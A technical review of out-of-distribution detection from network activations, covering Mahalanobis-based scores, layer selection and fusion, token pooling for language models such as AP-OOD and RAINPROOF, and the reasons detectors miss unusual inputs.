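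Suppose an input has p-values of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.02 at three layers. Fisher's method combines them by adding their natural logarithms and multiplying the sum by −2, which gives 18.4. If the layers were independent, ordinary inputs would average 6, and only about 0.5% would reach 18.4. Layers of a network aren't independent, so the threshold should come from the combined scores of held-out reference inputs.

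Another approach, used in *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025), is to pick a few layers using unlabeled reference images. The experiments mainly use CLIP, a network trained on image-caption pairs to give matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". A softmax over these similarities gives class probabilities, and the largest one is a confidence score. These detectors use intermediate layers but score images by this confidence, not by distance to stored activations.

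Meza De la Jara and colleagues first tested single layers of seven types of pretrained network, with ImageNet as the reference set. The final layer was usually the best, and intermediate layers rarely beat it by more than a little. This seems to conflict with the results of Guglielmo and Masana, but the tests used different methods. Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed each layer's features through the network's final projection or classification head, which was trained only on final-layer features. This probably put early layers at a disadvantage. Guglielmo and Masana used a score that doesn't depend on the head, and they chose the layer and the direction of the score based on the test results.

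Averaging the confidence scores of several layers worked better than using any single one. The largest gains came from combining three to six layers, always including the final one, and adding more often brought little or made the results worse. The method chooses the combination in four steps:

1. List the candidate combinations of layers that include the final layer.
2. For each one, compute the average confidence score of every unlabeled reference image.
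3. Sort these scores into the bins of a histogram and compute its entropy, −Σ p_b log p_b, where p_b is the share of images in bin b.
4. Keep the combination with the lowest entropy.

If 70% of the scores fall in one of four bins and 10% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. If they are spread evenly, it is 1.39, so the method prefers the first combination. The idea is that OOD images stand out more when the scores for ordinary images are concentrated. But the criterion uses no information about OOD images. A combination that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy and detect nothing. Including the final layer probably makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

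On ImageNet, the method reduced the average share of OOD images missed by a CLIP network from 42.3% to 30.7%. Most of the improvement came from textures, where the share fell from 57.3% to 25.5%. On SUN, a collection of scenes, the share rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

The gains from fusing layers also depended on the network. CLIP's layers differ considerably but usually predict the same class, so each one adds some information. Ordinary supervised transformers had more redundant layers, with nearly uniform probabilities in the early ones, and fusing them changed little. SigLIP 2, a newer network also trained on images and text, gained less reliably than CLIP because its probabilities were flat at every layer.

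The best combination was stable within a reference set but differed between reference sets, so the selection has to be repeated for each one. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports that the useful depth in medical images likewise varied with the type of scan. Its method also selects layers using in-distribution images and always keeps the final layer.

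*X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes the feature vectors from several layers of a pretrained transformer, weighting each layer by its calculated importance, and computes the Mahalanobis distance on the result. Mixing is simple in a standard transformer because every layer produces vectors of the same length, but it can lose information because an unusual value at one layer can cancel an opposite one at another. When in-distribution images are available, Wei and colleagues also fine-tune a small part of the network on them, which they report balances accuracy and detection well.

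*Prototype Fusion* (2026) builds a prototype for each class from the features of several layers and compares new inputs with the prototypes by cosine similarity. It builds the prototypes only from in-distribution data, and it needs class labels for the reference images but no further training.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The networks Janiak and colleagues compared are all transformers, but they learned from different data. The table shows the share of OOD images missed at the 95% threshold, averaged over five collections. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. EVA02 first learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels.

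| Network | Labels used in training | Plain Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 45.7% | 44.9% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then the 1,000 classes | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| EVA02-B | ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| EVA02-B | ImageNet-21k, then the 1,000 classes | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| DINOv2 | None | 33.8% | 41.4% |

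With the plain distance, fine-tuning on the reference set's own classes reduced the share missed by 17.5 percentage points for ViT-B and 15.7 for EVA02-B. With the relative distance, it helped ViT-B only a little and made EVA02-B slightly worse.

A likely reason is that a network trained on 21,000 classes has many features that vary among ImageNet images but don't separate their thousand classes. The relative distance cancels this kind of variation, and Ren and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning removes it.

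DINOv2 doesn't fit this pattern. It wasn't fine-tuned on ImageNet, yet its plain distance was among the best in the comparison, and the relative distance did worse on all five collections. So knowing that a network was pretrained but not fine-tuned isn't enough to choose between the two scores, because how it learned its features also matters.

A network's classification accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects OOD images. The ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned had 78.5% accuracy and missed 35.7% of OOD images with the plain distance. DeiT3, another transformer, was more accurate (83.5%) but missed more of them (43.3%). Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a similar finding by Krumpl and colleagues, who compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. No detector was best for all of them. Average AUROC rose with accuracy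 only up to a point, and it fell slightly for training recipes that gained accuracy through strong regularization.

### Predicting a network's performance from reference data

If accuracy doesn't identify a good network, some other measurement on the reference set might. Janiak and colleagues propose multiplying two numbers. The first is the local intrinsic dimension m, the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. They estimate it from the distances r₁, …, r_k to a point's k nearest neighbors:

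m = −1 / [ (1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ / r_k) ]

If the data fill a flat region of D dimensions evenly, the number of neighbors within a distance r grows as r^D. Then rⱼ/r_k is about (j/k)^(1/D), the average of its logarithm is about −1/D, and the formula returns about D. The vectors may have 768 entries while m is much smaller.

The second number measures how quickly the variance within classes falls from one principal component to the next. It is the slope s of the line that best fits the logarithm of each component's variance plotted against its rank. With |s| = 0.01, each component has about 1% less variance than the one before it, and the last of 768 components has about 1/2,100 of the variance of the first.

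Networks with a lower m·|s| tended to miss fewer OOD images with the plain distance, the relative distance and the single-Gaussian version. The measure takes little compute and needs only reference data, but the evidence for it is a correlation across about twenty transformers with one reference set, ImageNet.

m·|s| is also harder to use than the correlation suggests. Janiak and colleagues use it to set β, the power in their adjustable normalization. For a single network, they compute m·|s| at many values of β and choose the β at the most pronounced peak or dip. This is usually a peak, although lower values are better when comparing networks. They acknowledge that a pattern across networks need not hold within one network.

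Tuning β gains little over setting it to 1, as in Mahalanobis++. Averaged over the 21 networks, the tuned version missed 37.2% of OOD images and Mahalanobis++ missed 37.6%, compared with 40.4% for the plain distance. The tuned version was better than both fixed settings on 10 networks, tied with the better one on 4 and was worse than it on 7. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Janiak and colleagues list as one limitation that they tested only image networks with ImageNet as the reference set.

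Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier try to predict which scores will suit a network, rather than how well one score will do. They trained VGG-13 convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers on four small image datasets, using several training methods. They compared 22 scores and measured neural collapse in eight ways, such as how evenly the class means are spaced and how closely they align with the last layer's weights.

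In the convolutional networks, geometric scores did well on images far from the training data, and the class means were closely aligned with the weights. The fine-tuned transformers showed much weaker neural collapse, and the best scores for them often measured how much of a feature vector falls outside the main directions of the reference data.

They used these measurements to train a simple model that recommends scores for a new network. They trained it on the VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks, without giving it any OOD images for the new networks. They measured its regret, the difference in error between the best recommended score and the best of all 22 scores. For mid-distance OOD images, the regret was 0.88, compared with 3.56 for the best single fixed score, a reduction of 75%. The reduction was 55% for near-OOD images and 80% for far-OOD images.

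These percentages exaggerate what the measurements contribute. The model recommends about eight scores for each network, and the regret counts only the best of them, which a user would still have to identify. Any list of eight therefore has an advantage over a single score, and random lists of eight had a regret of 1.38 on the mid-distance images. Compared with random lists, the recommendations reduce regret by 36% for near-OOD and mid-distance images and by 65% for far-OOD ones. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, random lists did about as well as the recommendations. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the measurements select detectors well only between closely related convolutional networks.

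### Frozen networks without labels

Fine-tuning and class means both require labels, which many reference sets don't have. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, by Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, tests detectors that use neither. The detectors work on one vector per input, computed from a late layer of a pretrained network. The experiments cover 59 network-task pairs, 51 with images and 8 with text.

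They compared two detectors. The global one is the marginal Mahalanobis distance, with one Gaussian for all the reference vectors. The local one, ReSCOPED, first trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from the reference vectors. From this model they estimate two quantities at a point z: s(z), the direction and rate at which the log-density of the data increases fastest, and κ(z), a measure of how sharply the log-density curves. The detector computes the ratio

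T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

and asks how rare this value is among the reference inputs.

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) is the squared length of z divided by d. With 768 dimensions, ordinary points have a T close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A point at the center has T = 0, which almost never occurs, so ReSCOPED scores it as very unusual, while the Mahalanobis distance scores it as the most ordinary point possible.

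The table shows AUROCs for both detectors. DINOv3 is a successor of DINOv2. Qwen3 is a family of language models, and the ones here range from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. BERT is an older and smaller language model. In CLINC150, the reference set contains requests to a digital assistant, and the OOD inputs are requests the assistant doesn't support. In SST, the reference set contains movie reviews, and the OOD inputs come from other text collections. For text, the detector averages the vectors of all tokens.

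| Reference set | Network | Global (Mahalanobis) | Local (ReSCOPED) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 200 classes, near-OOD | DINOv3 small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| | DINOv3 base | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| | DINOv3 large | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| CLINC150 | BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| SST | BERT | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.939 | 0.764 |
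| | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The two detectors performed almost equally well on the largest network of each family, and Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as networks grow. Their frozen networks also performed nearly as well as fine-tuned ones. With CIFAR-100 as the reference set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, ReSCOPED had an AUROC of 0.943 on the large DINOv3.

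A larger network didn't always improve detection. On SST, the global detector did better with BERT than with any Qwen3 model. With CIFAR-10 as the reference set, its AUROC on house numbers fell from 0.997 with the small DINOv3 to 0.983 with the large one. The network's generation mattered more than its size. At the same size, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.761 for the first DINO, 0.829 for DINOv2 and 0.990 for DINOv3. On CIFAR-100 images, which are near-OOD, DINOv2 was the best of the three.

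ReSCOPED also relied on some OOD examples for tuning. Barkley and colleagues chose its noise level by testing how well it separated house numbers from photographs of celebrities, then kept that setting for every other experiment. The global detector's only comparable setting is a small constant that keeps the covariance matrix invertible. Since the global detector did about as well as ReSCOPED on the larger networks, it is the safer choice when no labels are available.

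### Choosing without OOD examples

The results on fine-tuning conflict. Barkley and colleagues found that frozen networks were enough, while Janiak and colleagues found that frozen networks trained on ImageNet-21k gave some of the worst plain distances. Most of the frozen image networks in the first study belong to the DINO family, and DINOv2 also did well in the second. The evidence is therefore stronger for frozen DINO features than for frozen features in general.

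Studies also disagree about how much the choice of score matters. One comparison found an AUROC difference of 0.005, which suggests that the choice hardly matters, but it covered only two scores and a few large networks. On DINOv2, Janiak and colleagues found that the plain and relative distances differed by 7.6 percentage points in the share of OOD images they missed.

Someone with no OOD examples can't find out which score is best for a particular network, so it makes sense to choose one that rarely does badly. The table summarizes Janiak and colleagues' results with that in mind. The first two columns give the share of OOD images missed, averaged over five collections. The middle column shows each score's result on its worst of the 21 networks, and the last column covers only the near-OOD images of NINCO.

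| Score, last layer | Average network | Worst network | NINCO, average network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.6% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| Nearest neighbor | 42.3% | 55.0% | 49.3% |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 40.4% | 56.5% | 46.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 37.6% | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.3% | 44.9% | 42.8% |
| Relative, normalized | 37.5% | 45.2% | 42.1% |

With class labels, the best default is the relative distance on normalized features from the last layer. It had the lowest averages in the table and the second-lowest worst case, nearly tied with the unnormalized version. Müller and Hein also found that normalization improved the Mahalanobis distance on most of their 44 networks. Networks like DINOv2 are an exception, because the relative distance lost some of the plain distance's advantage there. Without labels, a single Gaussian on the last layer of a large self-supervised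 network is a reasonable substitute.

Other layers are worth adding to the final one when the unusual inputs are likely to differ in appearance, such as scans from a new machine. They should be chosen using only reference data, through p-values or a selection on unlabeled images. Picking a single hidden layer because it did well on one set of OOD images is risky, since the best layer changes with the kind of unusual input.

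## Turning a text's activations into one score

An image classifier gives a detector one feature vector per image. A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so a 500-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 16,000 vectors. The detector has to pick a layer and turn its 500 vectors into one score, usually without class labels, because a model that writes free text has no short list of classes whose means could serve as reference points.

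### What to compare with, and what to score

The broadest reference set for a language model is its pretraining data, which works for small research models with public data. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) lists three obstacles for large models: developers keep the data private, it covers so much that text outside it is hard to find, and training in several phases makes it unclear which data counts as in-distribution.

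Fine-tuning data gives a narrower reference for what counts as in-distribution. A model fine-tuned to summarize BBC articles was probably pretrained on articles from many other publishers, but a CNN article is still unusual relative to the fine-tuning set. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses the training data of a guardrail, a model that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe. That data is labeled, so the detector can compute a mean for each class and take the smaller of an input's distances to the two means, as in the 2018 Mahalanobis detector.

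A set of approved prompts is even narrower. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses such a set, fitting a mean and covariance to a model's activations on trusted examples. These sets tend to be small. If there are fewer prompts than features, the detector has to use fewer directions, add a small constant to every variance or switch to nearest neighbors.

A detector can score the prompt, the reply or both. Scoring the prompt takes less compute because the detector can stop an unusual request before the model writes anything. In a timing test by Hofmann and colleagues, a summarization model took about 28 milliseconds to read a batch of 32 texts and about 35 seconds to write the summaries. A reply's vectors also reflect what the model did with the prompt, which may matter more to someone worried about the model's behavior.

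### Last token, average or maximum

The simplest way to get one vector for a text is to take the last token's vector. Most current language models are decoder-only, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole text. In chat prompts, the last token is often the same formatting marker, which removes variation caused by the final word.

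The usual alternative is mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all S tokens:

z̄ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_S) / S

The mean-pooled Mahalanobis score then uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of the averages of the reference texts:

score = (z̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z̄ − μ)

The relative Mahalanobis distance works without class labels if a Gaussian fitted to general text, such as web pages, replaces the overall Gaussian. The score is then the distance to the reference data minus the distance to general text. Ren and colleagues introduced this score for language models in a follow-up to their work on the relative distance.

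*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) offers some support for averaging activations over tokens. It measured how well a language model's vectors for text matched an image network's vectors for the corresponding pictures. The average over generated tokens matched the image vectors better than any single token's vector did, and the averages lay in a more compact region than the last-token vectors did. A compact reference set usually makes distances more useful, but the paper did not test OOD detection.

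Averaging activations over tokens dilutes a signal that appears in only a few of them. If the activations of ten tokens in a 500-token prompt each shift 20 units in the same direction, the average shifts only 0.4 units. An average over many tokens also varies less than an average over few, so a text's length affects its score.

Scoring each token separately avoids the dilution. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which detects failures in models that control robots, computes a Mahalanobis distance at each token position and keeps the largest. This suits a model that outputs a fixed number of tokens, one per planned action. In ordinary text, the token at a given position has no consistent role. A longer text also has more chances to contain an extreme token, so the largest distance would tend to grow with length.

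*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) measures each generated token's distance to tokens from correct answers and to tokens from incorrect answers. A trained calibrator combines these distances with the model's own confidence, and the method merges the results into one score for the reply. The method needs a reference set of answers already marked right or wrong.

### What an average hides

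Suppose each token has a single activation, and every reference text has two tokens, with activations −1 and 1. A new text has two tokens, both with activation 0. The average activation is 0 for every one of these texts, so every score computed from the average is the same for the new text as for a reference text, even though neither of the new text's tokens resembles a reference token.

Hofmann and colleagues give a two-dimensional example of the same failure. Each reference text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1), so every text's average is near the origin. Along the diagonal through the reference tokens, the reference values are about 1.4 and −1.4 and the OOD values are both about 0, which is the one-dimensional example on a larger scale.

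Their remedy, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens themselves. It starts from a way of rewriting the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over D directions, where D is the number of features:

d² = (w₁ᵀz̄ − w₁ᵀμ)² + … + (w_Dᵀz̄ − w_Dᵀμ)²

Each wⱼ can be a principal component divided by the standard deviation of the data along it, which gives the form of the distance as squared offsets divided by variances. AP-OOD learns its own vectors wⱼ, called heads, and pools the tokens separately for each one:

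1. Multiply every token's vector by wⱼ, which gives one number per token, qₛ = wⱼᵀzₛ.
2. Turn these numbers into weights that add up to 1 with a softmax, so that token s gets a weight proportional to exp(β·qₛ).
3. Average the numbers qₛ using these weights.
4. Do the same for all the tokens of all the reference texts, as if they formed one long text.
5. Square the difference between the two results, and add up the squares over all heads.

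The setting β controls how strongly the weights favor tokens with a large qₛ. In the one-dimensional example, with w = 1 and β = 1, the reference tokens −1 and 1 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88, and their weighted average is 0.76. The new text's tokens get equal weights and average 0. The squared difference from the reference average is therefore 0.58 for the new text and 0 for a reference text.

Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the heads to make the distances of the reference texts small. This alone would shrink every wⱼ to zero, so the loss also subtracts log‖wⱼ‖² for each head to offset this. With β = 0, all tokens get the same weight, and AP-OOD reduces to the mean-pooled Mahalanobis distance if it has D heads equal to the directions above. The full method gives each head several vectors instead of one and takes the softmax over all pairs of tokens and vectors.

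### How much attention pooling helps

The main test used PEGASUS, a summarization model fine-tuned on BBC articles, with 100,000 of those articles as the reference set. The OOD texts were CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit posts, chat conversations, and articles from a collection covering 38 news publications. The table shows the share of OOD texts missed at the 95% threshold when the detectors scored the input text. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map reference texts close to one point and scores a new text by its distance from that point. All the detectors except AP-OOD use mean pooling.

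| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 publications | Reddit | Chats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 39.7% |
| Nearest neighbor | 99.4% | 88.5% | 51.3% | 3.1% | 60.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

Mean pooling was good enough to detect Reddit posts and chats, which look nothing like BBC articles, but it failed on news from other publishers. Nearly all of AP-OOD's gain came from that news.

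A second experiment suggests that the attention weights matter. With the same training, the detector missed 58.6% on average at β = 0 and 4.0% at β = 0.25. The comparison with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance is harder to interpret, because the trained version with β = 0 did worse than that distance. The trained version isn't an exact copy of the older method, since it had only 256 heads for 1,024 features and its loss favors directions in which the reference data vary little.

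Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD only on reference texts here, but chose β and the number of heads by testing on held-out web text that served as outliers. The share missed rose to 25.4% with β = 0.03, the smallest nonzero value they tried. The mean-pooled Mahalanobis distance doesn't require choosing either setting.

AP-OOD's advantage on this task nearly disappeared when 10,000 outlier texts were available for training. It missed 0.1% of the OOD texts, while a simple classifier trained to separate reference texts from outliers missed 1.0%. The relative Mahalanobis distance, with its second Gaussian fitted to the same outliers, missed 22.8%.

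Scoring the generated summaries instead of the articles changed the ranking of the older methods. The miss rate fell from 60.6% to 39.0% for nearest-neighbor distance, stayed about the same for Mahalanobis distance, at 41.5%, and rose to 16.3% for AP-OOD. Perplexity's miss rate was 63.2%. Its AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.42, so the model's summaries of those articles tended to have slightly lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles.

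English-to-French translation was much harder for every detector. When scoring the translations, AP-OOD missed 70.4% of OOD texts, perplexity 77.1% and the Mahalanobis distance 84.3%. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity does relatively well here because a sentence has few good translations, while an article has many good summaries, so a surprising summary may still be normal. The relative distance improved the average result but usually scored legal texts as less OOD than in-distribution texts, with an AUROC of 0.30 on the input side. This can happen when a text is further from general web text than the reference data are, because the subtraction then removes too much.

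Both of these models have a separate encoder that reads the input, unlike a current chat assistant. The test closest to an assistant's design used Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter decoder-only model, with its public pretraining data as the reference set. The OOD texts were forum posts from 4chan, company reports, articles on long Covid, hospital records and tweets.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Average share missed |
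|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.776 | 59.3% |
| Mean-pooled Mahalanobis | 0.678 | 76.1% |
| Mean-pooled nearest neighbor | 0.653 | 89.6% |
| AP-OOD | 0.867 | 55.8% |

Both mean-pooled distances did worse than perplexity, which needs no stored data. On 4chan posts, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.35, meaning the posts tended to look more ordinary than the pretraining text. AP-OOD had the best AUROC but missed more 4chan posts and company reports than perplexity did at the 95% threshold. Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about large models.

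### Several clusters in text features

Averaging can cause errors, and so can fitting a single Gaussian to the averages. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) plotted the encoder vectors of translation models along their main principal components and found several groups. A single Gaussian can score an input that falls between groups as ordinary, and translation has no class labels that would allow one Gaussian per group. They identified the groups from the plot alone, without a statistical test.

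RAINPROOF, their alternative, avoids activations altogether and compares next-token probabilities:

1. Let the model generate an output for each reference text, and record the probabilities it gives to the whole vocabulary at each step.
2. Average these over the steps, which leaves one probability distribution per text, and store it.
3. Compute the same average for a new input.
4. Measure how much it differs from each stored distribution, and use the smallest difference as the score.

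This is a nearest-neighbor search with k = 1, so the stored distributions can form any number of clusters. The measure of difference is the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable parameter α. At α = ½ it is

D(p‖q) = −2 · log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the new input's average distribution is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Its divergence is 0.04 from a stored distribution of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 0.63 from one of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The score is the smaller of the two, 0.04. Smaller values of α give unlikely tokens more influence, and values near zero worked best in a test on dialogue. Storing more than about 1,200 reference texts hardly helped.

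A simpler version needs no reference texts. It averages the divergence between each next-token distribution and a uniform one, so it depends only on how concentrated the predictions are. The table shows AUROCs for both versions and for a single Gaussian fitted to encoder or other hidden activations. BLOOMZ is a multilingual model whose developers did not specifically train it on German.

| OOD inputs | Single Gaussian | RAINPROOF, with reference texts | RAINPROOF, without |
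|---|---|---|---|
| Another language, such as Catalan for a Spanish model | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Another subject, such as medical text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Another kind of dialogue | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| German prompts to BLOOMZ | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The single Gaussian beat the reference version on language changes and was only slightly behind it on dialogue, so having several clusters does not by itself ruin the Mahalanobis distance. Barkley and colleagues likewise found that one Gaussian did about as well as a local detector on the text features of their largest language model. RAINPROOF's clearest advantage is that it works when a model's interface returns probabilities for the whole vocabulary but not activations. It still averages over the steps of the output, so it can miss differences that cancel out.

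### Which layer of a language model

*Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (Darrin, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of layers for text, though it predates the current generation of models. It covers text classifiers built on BERT and related models, with up to 150 labeled classes and more than 180 pairs of reference and OOD datasets in four languages. The best layer changed from one OOD dataset to the next and was rarely the last.

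Their method combines the layers with a second detector, which measures how unusual a text's list of layer scores is. Guglielmo and Masana later did much the same for image classifiers, but the approach worked far better on text than on images. The best version scored a text at each layer by its highest cosine similarity to any training text. Its second detector projected the lists of scores onto random directions and measured how close the new text's list was to the edge of the training lists. The average AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.92 for the same cosine score at the last layer alone. The method also beat choosing the best layer for each dataset with OOD labels.

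The gain depended heavily on which score was paired with which way of combining layers. With Mahalanobis distances at each layer, the best second detector raised the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.94, and averaging the layers lowered it to 0.74. The 0.99 was the best result from 24 such pairings, all compared on the same benchmark, so it is probably somewhat too high.

For large decoder-only models, there is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on which layers work best for OOD detection. AdaptiveGuard averages the token vectors of the second-to-last layer, the work on "quirky" models computes distances at each layer, and AP-OOD compares prompts with replies but doesn't compare layers. These results are not enough to rank the layers. The last layer may be a poor choice because its vectors are used to predict the next token, and two texts on different subjects can have the same next word. Middle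 layers may hold more information about the subject, but this is a guess that hasn't been tested on OOD detection with large models.

The results on BERT don't establish which layer to use in a large model, because those networks were fine-tuned on class labels, which shaped their last layers around a few categories. For a large model, it is better to compute scores at several layers and convert each to a p-value using held-out reference texts than to rely on a layer that did well in a paper on another model.

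## Why unusual inputs can score as ordinary

Every distance score, for images or for text, rests on three claims:

1. An unusual input produces activations that differ from those of the reference inputs.
2. Activations that differ from the reference activations also lie far from them.
3. When unusual inputs lie farther out as a group, they tend to score higher one by one.

All three assumptions hold often enough for detectors to be useful, but each has exceptions. Logit-based scores, which don't measure distance, rely on a similar assumption that the classifier is less confident about unusual inputs, and this also has exceptions.

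### Activations that overlap

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, and it classified about 95% of its test images correctly. When they gave it images of dogs, the activations overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks probably fit dogs just as well.

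This failure has an older name, feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as a network mapping ordinary and unusual inputs to the same place in feature space. One remedy is to regularize the feature space during training. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) did this, and in its test the densities of ordinary and OOD features no longer overlapped. This doesn't help someone who has to monitor a network that is already trained.

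A network separates the classes it has learned to recognize. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, then left cats out of the detector's reference set. Nearest-neighbor distance separated cats from the other classes with an AUROC of 0.992. The comparison with the three-class network isn't clean, because the ResNet-50 had also been trained on ImageNet, but it suggests that cats and dogs overlapped because of what the small network had learned, not because of a flaw in the distance measure.

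To measure how much error comes from overlapping activations, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labeled ordinary and OOD activations and is tested on new ones. A real detector never has those labels, so the oracle's AUROC estimates the best that any detector could do with the same activations. They call 1 minus that AUROC the irreducible error.

Among the OOD sets tested with the oracle on ImageNet-trained networks, ImageNet-OOD was the hardest. It contains photographs from ImageNet-21k classes outside the usual 1,000. Even the largest network, a giant version of DINOv2, had an irreducible error of more than 5% on this set.

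The oracle is linear, so a nonlinear score can outperform it. Suppose ordinary inputs lie near 0 on a line and unusual ones near −5 or 5. A linear classifier can't separate the two groups, because half of the unusual inputs lie on each side, but distance from 0 separates them perfectly. The oracle also uses only one layer, and an earlier layer may keep a difference that the last one has lost.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that when the same input could come from either the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution source, no procedure that learns only from in-distribution data can approach the lowest possible error for every such pair of sources. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that several of these negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Both papers study worst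 cases, so their results don't establish how often detectors fail on real data.

### Differences that the distance drowns out

Activations on unusual inputs can differ clearly from ordinary ones without lying far from them. In a simulation by Ren and colleagues, uninformative directions hid a large shift in one dimension. Suppose a network has 768 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary inputs, and unusual inputs differ only by a shift of 4 in one feature. A classifier trained on labeled examples that uses only that feature has an AUROC of 0.998, while the Mahalanobis distance over all 768 features has an AUROC of only 0.61. Using just 32 features, including the shifted one, would raise the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.88.

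Li and colleagues measured this effect on two ResNets and two vision transformers. They computed principal components from the ordinary and OOD activations together, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best result. This selection raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the plain distance and the oracle.

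The best components to keep depend on the OOD data, so nobody can choose them in advance. With a small vision transformer, the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD were much worse for detecting textures and iNaturalist's plants and animals. In the example with 768 features, a detector that keeps only 32 performs at chance when the shift is in one of the other 736.

Balachandran proves that if ordinary and unusual activations form Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends only on the size of the shift between them in standard deviations, not on its direction. Ordinary data doesn't show which way unusual inputs will move, so a detector fitted to it alone has to spread its sensitivity over every direction.

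The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to cancel the effect of uninformative directions using only reference data. In Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-OOD, it improved detection for the ResNets, but improved it little or not at all for the transformers and sometimes made it worse. The same was true of ViM, a score that combines features with logits.

A more accurate description of the reference data doesn't always improve detection. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centered at 0, and unusual inputs follow the same curve centered at 2. Scoring inputs by their distance from 0, the true center of the ordinary data, gives an AUROC of 0.855. Scoring them by their distance from a point far to the left gives 0.921, even though that point is nowhere near the center. But if the unusual inputs are centered at −2 instead, scoring by distance from the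 far-left point gives only 0.079.

Li and colleagues found something similar in the activations of an ImageNet ResNet-50. As they gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which weights every direction equally, the resulting model fitted the ImageNet activations less and less well, while the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. Balachandran tried the same replacement on a detector for text, documents and images, and it helped in four of six settings. The replacement is unlikely to be a general fix, because Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal for house numbers in the low-variance directions, which the identity matrix gives less weight.

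### Confident predictions on unusual inputs

Softmax confidence and energy also fail when unusual and ordinary inputs have overlapping activations, because both scores are computed from the logits, which depend on the last layer's activations. Li and colleagues separately argue that logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose, and that this uncertainty can be low for an unusual input or high for an ordinary one.

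Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug. The classifier rightly gives these images low confidence. When Li and colleagues compared just these images with ImageNet-OOD, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

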